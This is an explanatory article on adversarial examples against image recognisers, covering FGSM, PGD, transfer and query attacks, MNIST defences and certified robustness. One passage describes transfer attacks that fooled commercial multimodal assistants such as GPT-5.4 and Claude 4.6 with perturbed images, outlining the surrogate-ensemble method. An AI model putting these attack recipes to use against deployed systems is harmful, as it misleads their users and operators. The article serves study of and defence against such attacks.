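# Adversarial Examples and Why Complex Image Recognition Is Still Not Secure Against Them

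## What is an adversarial example, and how is one made?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, an attacker adds a faint pattern, called a perturbation, to a photograph that an image recogniser had labelled correctly. The photograph looks unchanged to a person, but the recogniser now labels it as something else, often with high confidence. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives the example of a tabby cat picture that a model labels correctly with 88% confidence. The model labels a copy that people can hardly tell from the original as guacamole, with 99% confidence.

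Researchers have found ways to train models that recognise handwritten digits to withstand a limited form of this attack. Everyday photographs have proved harder, though the best models for them now resist very small perturbations on most images. Carlini counts more than nine thousand papers in ten years, yet no defence has made photograph recognition both accurate and dependable under attack.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to study adversarial examples. First, some attackers have a motive. A spammer wants a message to pass a filter, and a malware author wants a file to pass a scanner, though Carlini admits that nobody will profit from making a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. Second, adversarial examples expose worst cases that random testing misses. A system that fails once in a billion trials has a more than 99.9%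 chance of getting through a million random trials without a failure, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly. Third, the paper treats resistance to attack as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy, because a classifier that beats people on normal test images can drop to the level of random guessing once an attacker perturbs them.

Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term, argues for a broad definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). Under this definition, the change can be large, and the attacker doesn't have to start from an existing image. Goodfellow counts a photo of an apple in a mesh bag, a setting chosen to confuse a model, which tagged the photo only as "material". An input qualifies if the attacker meant it to cause a mistake and there is some standard for the correct answer. The term excludes tampering with the training data, known as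 poisoning, because an adversarial example is given to a model after training. Most research still studies small perturbations of existing images, because their correct labels are not in doubt.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel for a colour one, and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. The scores depend on the image and on the model's parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, which researchers collectively write as θ.

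Training sets the parameters θ using a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how bad the model's answer is on an image x with true label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. This loss is close to 0 when the probability is close to 1, and it rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01.

Each entry in the gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss would rise if one number increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. In training, those numbers are the model's parameters, and an algorithm moves them a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry for each number in the image, and a positive entry means that slightly brightening that pixel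 would make the model's answer worse. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, produces all the entries in a single backward pass, so the attacker needs little more computation than it takes to classify the image once.

Carlini says, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Carlini contrasts this with ordinary software, which has no gradient to follow to its bugs, so people have to look for them one by one.

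### The three datasets

Three public collections of images account for most of the results on this subject.

| Dataset | Contents | Numbers per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels, grey | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny photographs, 32×32 pixels, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Full-size photographs, usually cropped to 224×224 pixels, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 |

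The datasets differ in content as well as size. A digit image shows ink on an empty background, while an ImageNet photograph may contain clutter, odd lighting and several objects. Some ImageNet classes are also so obscure that most people would struggle to identify them, and Goodfellow gives the example of the dhole, an Asian wild dog.

### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation, written δ, is a list of changes, one for each pixel value in the image, and a norm measures its size as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The three norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. In an MNIST digit with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2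 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4. Changing one pixel from black to white gives 1 in all three norms.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may make. Image files normally store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers tend to write small ℓ∞ budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the full range.

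Most image research uses the ℓ∞ norm, and Goodfellow gives a reason for this using MNIST. A 4 is still easy to read after random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel is added, but that noise has an ℓ2 norm of 4.8. The closest pair of different digits that Goodfellow found, a 4 and a 9, are only 2.83 apart in the ℓ2 norm (excluding 1s, which resemble 7s). An ℓ2 limit large enough to allow the harmless noise would therefore also let an attacker turn one digit into another. The ℓ∞ norm avoids this problem because the noise measures only 0.3, while changing the digit takes at least 0.76.

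If the budget is too large, an attack is no longer a meaningful test of a classifier. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier can recover a label.

### Threat models and three kinds of accuracy

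The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model even for research with no security purpose. Without one, nobody can say what result would refute a claim of robustness.

The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model and its parameters, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black-box" inconsistently, since some let the attacker send test images to the model and others do not, and some reveal the model's probabilities while others reveal only its final label. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing as the default, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a designer should assume the attacker knows how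 the system works. A model that truly resists white-box attacks also resists black-box ones, but a model that resists black-box attacks may still be vulnerable to white-box ones.

Three percentages describe a classifier's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget. This is an upper limit on the true figure, because a stronger attack may succeed on more of the images. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. It is the share that the classifier gets right and for which someone has proved that no perturbation within the budget can change its answer. If a model has 60% robust accuracy and 40% certified accuracy, the true figure is between 40% and 60%.

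True robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy, which is just an average over a few thousand test images. Showing that no harmful perturbation exists around even one photograph means ruling out every combination of small changes to its 150,528 pixel values, and testing a random sample of those combinations is only weak evidence that none is harmful.

### The discovery

Two groups developed gradient-based attacks at about the same time. Earlier in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues set out to test the kind of classifier used to detect spam and malware, and published the work as *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their method started with a malicious sample and followed the gradient to lower the classifier's score. If a step took the sample past a maximum distance from its starting point, the method projected it back to the edge of the permitted region.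 They demonstrated this on a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s in MNIST, altering a 3 until the classifier labelled it a 7. The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7.

The serious test was detecting malicious PDF files. The classifiers counted keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier. An attacker who did not know the classifier, and trained a substitute on just 100 samples, did only slightly worse. Neural networks looked much safer at first. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient is close to zero and so can't guide the attack. When they added a term that pulled the sample towards typical harmless files, the attack could make progress again.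 This is an early case of what is now called gradient masking, where the gradients no longer help the attacker but adversarial examples still exist.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what deep networks learn. They expected that a tiny change to an image would not change its label. To check, they took an image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest perturbation r, by ℓ2 norm, that made the network classify x + r as l while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the label l, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful perturbation.

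The search succeeded on every image they tried in every network they studied. Their best-known figure shows randomly chosen ImageNet pictures that the network AlexNet labelled correctly before the change and as ostriches after it. The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on a scale of 0 to 1, or less than two grey levels out of 255.

Two further findings from that work shaped the field. The first was that adversarial perturbations do far more damage than random noise. Szegedy and colleagues covered MNIST digits with so much noise that a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as strong brought accuracy to zero. The second was that a perturbation computed for one network often transferred to another with a different structure or different training images. Perturbations made for a network with 200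 units in each hidden layer led a smaller network to misclassify 20.3% of the images, while stronger random noise caused no errors. The rates varied widely between pairs of networks, and some were as low as 2%. Still, any transfer was evidence against the idea that adversarial examples were accidents of a particular training run.

### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a formula that needs one gradient. Close to the original image, the loss behaves roughly like a straight-line function of the perturbation:

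L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇ₓL

The dot stands for multiplying each pixel's change by that pixel's slope and adding up the products. The attacker wants this sum as large as possible while changing no pixel value by more than ε. Because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, the attacker can also decide each pixel separately. Where the slope is positive the best move is to add ε, and where it is negative the best move is to subtract ε. The steepness of the slope makes no difference to the choice. Written for the whole image at once, this gives the fast gradient sign method:

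x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

On the straight-line approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes.

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda from ImageNet. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that the network GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the perturbed picture "gibbon" with 99.3%. The network labelled the perturbation alone, which looks like coloured static, "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. A person would not see a gibbon in either the perturbed picture or the perturbation.

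The budget was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* points out that Goodfellow and colleagues changed the high-precision numbers that enter the network, and that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit picture. Saving the "gibbon" image as a normal 8-bit file would therefore restore the original panda image. The example assumes that an attacker can write directly to the model's input, which is a strong assumption but a common one in this research.

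Larger budgets do not have this problem. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger neural network to 89.4%, with the stronger network averaging 97.6% confidence in its wrong answers. They argue that a budget this large is fair on MNIST because each pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily. Mądry and colleagues later found that the same one-step attack with ε = 0.3 cut an undefended digit network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

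### A linear example by hand

For a linear classifier, the straight-line approximation is exact. Let the score be w·x, where x is the image as a list of d numbers, and a positive score means "panda" and a negative one means "gibbon". Suppose every weight in w has size 1/√d, with some weights positive and some negative, so that w has length 1 whatever the size of the image.

The attacker subtracts ε from each pixel value with a positive weight and adds ε to each one with a negative weight. Every pixel then lowers the score by ε/√d. There are d of them, so the total shift is

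d × ε/√d = ε√d

With ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, the score shifts by 0.44 for an MNIST-sized input, 0.87 for a CIFAR-sized one and 6.1 for an ImageNet-sized one. No pixel moves by more than four grey levels, but the many tiny changes all push the score in the same direction. Random signs would typically shift the score by about ε, or 0.016, at any image size, because most of the changes would cancel. Szegedy and colleagues had observed this gap between adversarial and random perturbations.

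The extra pixels in a photograph make it harder to defend only if the evidence for the correct class fails to grow along with them, which depends on the images and the model. Suppose someone enlarges an MNIST digit to 224×224 by repeating every pixel 64 times, and spreads the weights out to match. The attacker's shift grows eightfold, from 0.44 to 3.5, but the clean score's distance from zero also grows eightfold, so the attacker is no better off.

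The budgets that researchers typically allow, 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on ImageNet, give another reason for caution. The formula predicts that they shift the score by 8.4 on the digits and by 6.1 on the photographs, yet the digits are what researchers have learned to defend. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed linearity as the reason adversarial examples exist. This is one explanation among several, but treating the model as linear works as a way to make adversarial examples whether or not the explanation is right.

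### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method uses slopes measured at the original image, which become less accurate as the attacker changes the image more. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that one-step attacks on ImageNet produced error rates of 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. The error rate varied by at most six points across this sixteenfold increase in the budget, most likely because a single step in a fixed direction wastes most of a large budget.

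Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Return any pixel value that has left the budget, or the legal range, to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
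5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. If computing time allows, start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

If a pixel has value 120 and the budget is 8, its value may range from 112 to 128. A random start puts it at 125. The gradient is positive and the step size is 2, so the first step moves it to 127. The next gradient is also positive, so the second step takes it to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. If changes to other pixels later reverse the gradient's sign, the attack starts lowering the pixel's value, a correction that a one-step attack cannot make.

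For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 PGD steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used adversarial training, which means they trained the network on adversarial examples generated against it along the way. They generated those examples with 7 steps of two grey levels within a budget of 8, and used 20 such steps for the hardest test. The trained network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. Only the strength of the attack changed between the three attacks, not the model or the budget, so a robust accuracy figure is not very informative unless the attack is reported with it.

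To test whether a better attack could push the figure much lower, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart but reached nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they granted that an isolated perturbation with much higher loss might exist. This is good evidence for networks whose gradients are informative, but it does not extend to defences that spoil the gradients. For those, researchers design adaptive attacks using knowledge of the particular defence.

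### Choosing the wrong answer

An untargeted attack succeeds with any mistake. On ImageNet that can be easy, since confusing one breed of dog with a similar breed counts as an error. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, as the ostrich pictures did. Goodfellow's example is someone trying to get through a door controlled by face recognition. The system has to mistake the intruder for a person with access, since mistaking them for a stranger wouldn't open the door.

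For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true label y in the loss with the target label t, then lowers the loss instead of raising it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the one-step targeted formula as x' = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)). PGD can be adapted in the same way. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a model may look strong against them and still make many untargeted errors. Robust accuracy normally counts any wrong label as an error.

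### Attacks without access to the model

Most attackers outside a laboratory cannot compute the gradient of someone else's model, but they can use transfer instead. The attacker builds or downloads a surrogate model, makes adversarial examples against it with full white-box access, and sends them to the real target. Goodfellow describes two ways to make success more likely. If the attacker can query the target, they can train the surrogate to copy its outputs. Otherwise, they can look for perturbations that fool several surrogates at once, on the theory that these will probably fool the target too. In a 2016 experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, researchers attacked four ImageNet networks together and then tested the images on a fifth, whose accuracy was between 0% and 6%, depending on which network they had held out. The perturbations were large, averaging about 17 grey levels.

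Adversarial examples transfer much less well to a network with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under direct attack, 64.2% against examples made on an independently trained copy of itself, and 86.0% against examples made on a copy without adversarial training. Testing a defence only against transferred examples can therefore make it look far stronger than it is.

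The method still works on the largest current systems, which take both images and text and answer in sentences. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used as surrogates three versions of CLIP, an open model that maps pictures and captions into a common space of numbers. They adjusted a picture until CLIP's internal representation of it matched that of a different scene. To avoid relying on the quirks of any one surrogate, they used several of CLIP's later layers, not only the last, switched off random parts of the surrogates during the search, and penalised perturbations that worked on some surrogates but not others. They built the attack without querying the target models, and it succeeded on average 77.1% of the time across ten leading commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. An earlier method using the same three surrogates averaged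 36.2%, so most of the gain came from how they ran the search.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) also used a model's answers to guide the attack. The method covered patches of a picture one at a time, recorded how the model's description changed, and concentrated the perturbation on the patches that affected the description most. With an open model supplying the descriptions, the attack succeeded up to 93% of the time on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a limited number of queries to the target itself, the best rate was 97%. The average change stayed under about eight grey levels. In both papers, an attack succeeded if the model described a scene the attacker had chosen. This is a different task from picking one of 1,000 labels, so these rates can't be converted into robust accuracy on ImageNet.

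Other black-box attacks rely only on queries to the target. Nie and colleagues sort them by what the target returns. If it returns scores or probabilities, the attacker can change the image slightly and estimate the slope from the change in score. Doing this for every number in an ImageNet picture, with one query to raise the number and one to lower it, would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient, so practical methods change many pixels at once in random patterns. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that it already misclassifies and move step by step towards the original, staying just on the wrong side of the boundary between the two labels. Query attacks are slow, and an operator might notice the traffic, but they are valuable in testing because they do not need a gradient, so gradient masking does not stop them.

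### What it would mean for a defence to work

People who disagree about whether any defence works are often applying different standards. Under the most lenient standard, a defence only has to raise robust accuracy within a stated budget. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network meets this standard, since its robust accuracy of 45.8% is far above an undefended network's accuracy against PGD.

Under a more demanding standard, a defence must close the gap between robust and clean accuracy, so that an attacker gains nothing by attacking. Defences on CIFAR-10 are still far from this. A network in fourth place on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has a clean accuracy of 93.27% and a robust accuracy of 71.07%, so it classifies more than a fifth of the test images correctly only when they are not perturbed. The robust figure comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and the *RobustBench* paper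 invites outsiders to try adaptive attacks that might lower it further.

A defence also should not narrow the gap between clean and robust accuracy by lowering clean accuracy. Many defences give up some clean accuracy to gain robustness, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Goodfellow calculated that one ImageNet defence of the time was preferable to an undefended model only if at least 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. The calculation assumed that the defence's measured robust accuracy was correct, but Goodfellow warned that this figure was an upper limit.

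The strictest standard for a defence is that it secures a real system against people who want it to fail. Small-norm budgets were never a model of this. Goodfellow calls defending against small-norm attacks a toy game, useful for basic research because its rules are clear and it is hard to win. A real attacker may put stickers on a road sign, rotate the picture or use an entirely different image, and no ℓ∞ budget describes those options. Carlini and colleagues accept the criticism but still defend studying small perturbations, because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too, although success against them is little evidence of wider security. Averages over a test set are also the wrong measure for security, because an attacker who finds one image that works can send it every time, whether the model's robust accuracy is 71% or 99%.

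## Can a recogniser of handwritten digits be defended?

A recogniser of handwritten digits can largely be defended against one kind of attack. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained one that kept most of its accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The network was small, with two layers of filters that slide across the image and one large layer that combines their outputs. After adversarial training with PGD, its accuracy on clean test images was 98.8%, only slightly below the 99.2% that the same design reached with ordinary training.

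The network's robust accuracy fell as the attacks became stronger. It was 95.6% under the fast gradient sign method, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random starts.

The training worked only if it used a strong attack and the network was large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network of the same size on one-step examples, it scored 99.9% against the one-step attack but 0.0% against PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate.

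### Five years of public attacks

In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited anyone to attack a second network trained the same way. Contestants had to submit altered copies of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.3. At first they had the training code but not the network's parameters, and the best entry reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%.

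The organisers published the parameters in October 2017, which allowed white-box attacks. Their opening entry, PGD with 50 restarts, reduced accuracy to 89.62%. Researchers then tried new loss functions, new ways of choosing starting points and attacks that use no gradients. The best entry, from August 2021, reached 88.00%, and the contest closed in May 2022. Almost four years of white-box attacks had therefore lowered accuracy by a further 1.62 percentage points, or 162 images. This is much better evidence of robustness than researchers can usually offer for their own defence, though it covers only this network and this budget.

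### Why it is possible, in one pixel

Nearly every MNIST pixel is either background or ink, with a value close to 0 or 1. Suppose a background pixel has the value 0.05. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can raise it only to 0.35. If the recogniser first rounds every pixel at 0.5, the altered pixel becomes 0, just as the original would have. An ink pixel of 0.95 can fall to 0.65, which still rounds to 1. For pixels at exactly 0 or 1, rounding erases any change smaller than 0.5.

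The attacker can still flip the grey pixels at the edges of strokes, for example by raising one from 0.4 to 0.7, but an MNIST digit has few of these. In a photograph, pixel values are spread over the whole range, and a pixel at 126 out of 255 crosses the midpoint with a change of only two levels.

Mądry and colleagues did not build rounding into their network, but training produced something similar. Only three of the 32 filters in the first layer did any work, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter like this takes one pixel value x and computes

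max(0, αx − β)

for some constants α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a background pixel of 0.1 gives 0, and it still gives 0 after the attacker raises it to 0.4. An ink pixel of 1 gives 0.5, but it gives only 0.2 after the attacker lowers it to 0.7. This filter therefore removes changes to the background but lets some changes to the ink through, so it protects less than full rounding would.

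Thresholds are only part of the explanation. When the researchers built the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. The learned thresholds seem to fit the training budget closely, because the adversarially trained network's accuracy falls sharply once the budget goes slightly above 0.3.

### The same network under other norms

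An attacker outside the laboratory has no reason to respect an ℓ∞ limit. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested the published network under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 norms. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels the attacker changes, regardless of the size of each change. They compared the network with an ordinary network that rounds its input at 0.5, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar training image), and two models of their own, ABS and Binary ABS. They ran many attacks on each model and kept the most damaging result for each image.

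| Model | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | ℓ2, budget 1.5 | ℓ0, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Network with rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% | 53% | 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Mądry and colleagues' network was the most robust of the six under ℓ∞ and the least robust under ℓ0. Changing four of the 784 pixels was typically enough to fool it, compared with nine for the undefended network. A threshold doesn't help here because the attacker can turn a pixel from black to white.

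The ℓ2 result also shows how gradient masking can mislead a tester. PGD adapted to the ℓ2 norm left the network with 88% accuracy, which looks like strong robustness. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final label, reduced accuracy to 37%. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD could not fool the network even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, which is large enough to change which digit a person sees. They suspected that the thresholds were masking the gradient.

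Schott and colleagues also claim that Mądry and colleagues' network does little better than simple rounding. The median perturbation needed to fool each model was the same, 0.34 in the ℓ∞ norm. But at the standard budget of 0.3, the network scored 88% and rounding scored 64%, so adversarial training added a good deal. Schott and colleagues' broader point, that the choice of budget affects the ranking, is better supported. Binary ABS had a median of 0.44 and would have scored well above the network at a budget of 0.35.

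### Recognising a digit by drawing it

The same researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until a model assigned it a chosen label with at least 90% probability. Both the undefended network and Mądry and colleagues' network gave confident labels of 1 to images that a person would not recognise as any digit. Small-norm tests cannot detect this failure because they start from a real digit.

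Schott and colleagues designed ABS, short for analysis by synthesis, partly to fix this. For each of the ten digits they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to draw images of that digit from a short list of numbers called a code. To classify an image, ABS looks for the code that makes each of the ten networks draw the closest match. It tries 8,000 random codes per digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. Leaving out a constant, the score for digit y is

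score(y) = −‖G(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − penalty(z)

Here x is the image, G(z) is the drawing that digit y's network makes from code z, σ is a fixed number, and the penalty is larger for unusual codes. The recogniser picks the digit with the highest score.

This makes sudden changes of answer less likely. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5 can move the image at most 0.5 closer to or further from any drawing, so the scores change gradually. To handle noise, ABS adds a small constant to each digit's exponentiated score before turning the scores into probabilities. If an image resembles no digit, the constant is much larger than any of the exponentiated scores, and each digit gets a probability of about 10%. Binary ABS also rounds the pixels first, which explains its much better ℓ∞ result.

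The perturbations that fooled ABS often made the digit look partly like another one, so a person could see why the model had changed its answer. Those that fooled Mądry and colleagues' network were visible but made little sense to people.

It is less clear how far to trust the ABS figures. The model does not provide usable gradients, and its designers admit that this may have given it an unfair advantage. To compensate, they estimated gradients from the model's outputs and wrote an adaptive attack that moves the image in small steps towards the best drawing of a wrong digit. Under ℓ2, the model's accuracy was 85% against that attack and 80% against all the attacks combined.

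A later comparison, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), does not settle the matter because it copied the ABS figures from the original paper without rerunning the attacks, and described them as upper bounds. Its own experiments suggest that an unusual design may not be necessary. Under the Boundary Attack, a network trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 18.2% accuracy, while three networks trained against several norms at once kept 71.8% to 73.6%.

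ABS also scales badly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that each class needs its own generative model and its own search, and that Binary ABS works only on greyscale images. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the published procedure would make eight million trial drawings to classify one photograph. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of test images correctly.

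### Why success on digits is weak evidence

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already warned about defences that work only on MNIST. They studied ten defences that try to detect adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly, and broke all ten. On undefended networks, the perturbation needed to change the answer had an average ℓ2 norm of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10, which they describe as a tenfold difference.

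The difference per pixel value is larger still, because a CIFAR-10 image contains almost four times as many values. If spread evenly over the image, these perturbations would change each value by about 19 grey levels on MNIST and by less than one on CIFAR-10. The two networks had different designs, so the images may not account for all of the difference. Even so, the difference means that a defence tested on MNIST starts with a large advantage.

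One of the detectors relied on the empty border around MNIST digits. The digits sit in the middle of a larger frame, so the top two rows of pixels are empty 99.9% of the time. Attacks often put faint marks in this border, and the detector picked them up through a statistical summary of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between altered and unaltered images. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could avoid it.

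Another detector measured how closely the network's internal representation of an image resembled those of training images with the same label. On MNIST it caught even strong attacks that were not designed to evade it, and an adaptive attack needed an average perturbation of 3.81 to succeed. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored 80% of adversarial examples as more typical than the original photographs.

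In their experience, defences tested only on MNIST either could not produce an accurate classifier on CIFAR-10, gave no protection there, or were even weaker against attack there than the other defences in the study. They concluded that testing a defence on MNIST alone "is not sufficient". ABS, published the following year, also could not produce an accurate classifier on CIFAR-10.

### When the right answer changes

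Researchers have kept using MNIST despite this warning, partly because they have so few other successes to study. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls it "typically a poor choice" for studying defences, but uses it because it was the only dataset on which norm-bounded robustness was considered nearly solved. Its experiments exposed a different weakness, which Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues examined in more detail in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

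A defence against small perturbations assumes that no perturbation up to a chosen size, called the budget, changes the correct answer. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people read it as a different digit. If the budget is larger than ε*(x), a model that gives the same answer for every image within the budget of x must be wrong about some of them.

To make such images, Tramèr and colleagues searched the dataset for a similar-looking example of another digit, shifted or rotated it slightly to line up with the original, and altered the original to resemble it as closely as the limit on changes allowed. They then asked a group of people to label the results. They counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

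At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of images and people making the changes by hand succeeded on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. Goodfellow's figure for changing one digit into another is higher, at least 0.76, because Goodfellow measured the distance between existing images. People can read a digit as changed well before it matches another image in the dataset.

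The researchers then tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any perturbation of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered images and only 12% of the handmade ones. People still read about the same shares of these images as the original digit, which is what one would expect if the network never changed its answer. When an alteration changed the digit that people saw, the guarantee still held, but the guaranteed label was now wrong.

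More generally, the networks that best resisted ordinary attacks most often labelled these images differently from people. Even networks trained against perturbation budgets below 0.1 did worse on these images than undefended networks.

### How far "solved" is the right word

The best results at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 have improved since 2017. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists five defended MNIST networks. The strongest, far larger than Mądry and colleagues' network, has 99.26% accuracy on clean images and 96.31% under AutoAttack. The weakest, trained with a faster form of adversarial training, has 82.93% accuracy under the same attack, so the result depends on the method even for digits.

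In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report an MNIST network with 98.85% accuracy on clean images and 94.64% under AutoAttack. They also prove that it classifies 93.98% of the images correctly under any attack within the perturbation budget, so a stronger attack within that budget could lower the 94.64% by at most 0.66 points. They call performance on MNIST "already saturated", and their certified result beats the previous best by only 0.03 points.

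If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1, calling the problem "solved" is close to accurate. The best network that Melis and colleagues report at this limit drops only from 99.47% to 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. At a limit of 0.3, the strongest network in the 2025 list misclassifies 0.74% of clean images and 3.69% of attacked ones, about five times as many. Closing that gap completely may not be desirable, since some changes of this size really turn one digit into another.

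Schott and colleagues would call MNIST solved when a model has at least 99% clean accuracy and can be fooled only by images that look to people as if they could belong to either class. The 2025 and 2026 MNIST results do not show that any model meets this stricter standard, because they cover only ℓ∞ perturbations of real digits. Researchers have nearly solved the narrower problem of resisting small changes to each pixel in images where almost every pixel is black or white.

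## Why did so many ImageNet defences fail under stronger tests?

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers published dozens of defences for photo classifiers, many with high reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Most of those figures fell sharply when another group tried a stronger attack. Typically, the defence had only made adversarial examples harder for standard attacks to find, and they still existed close to almost every image.

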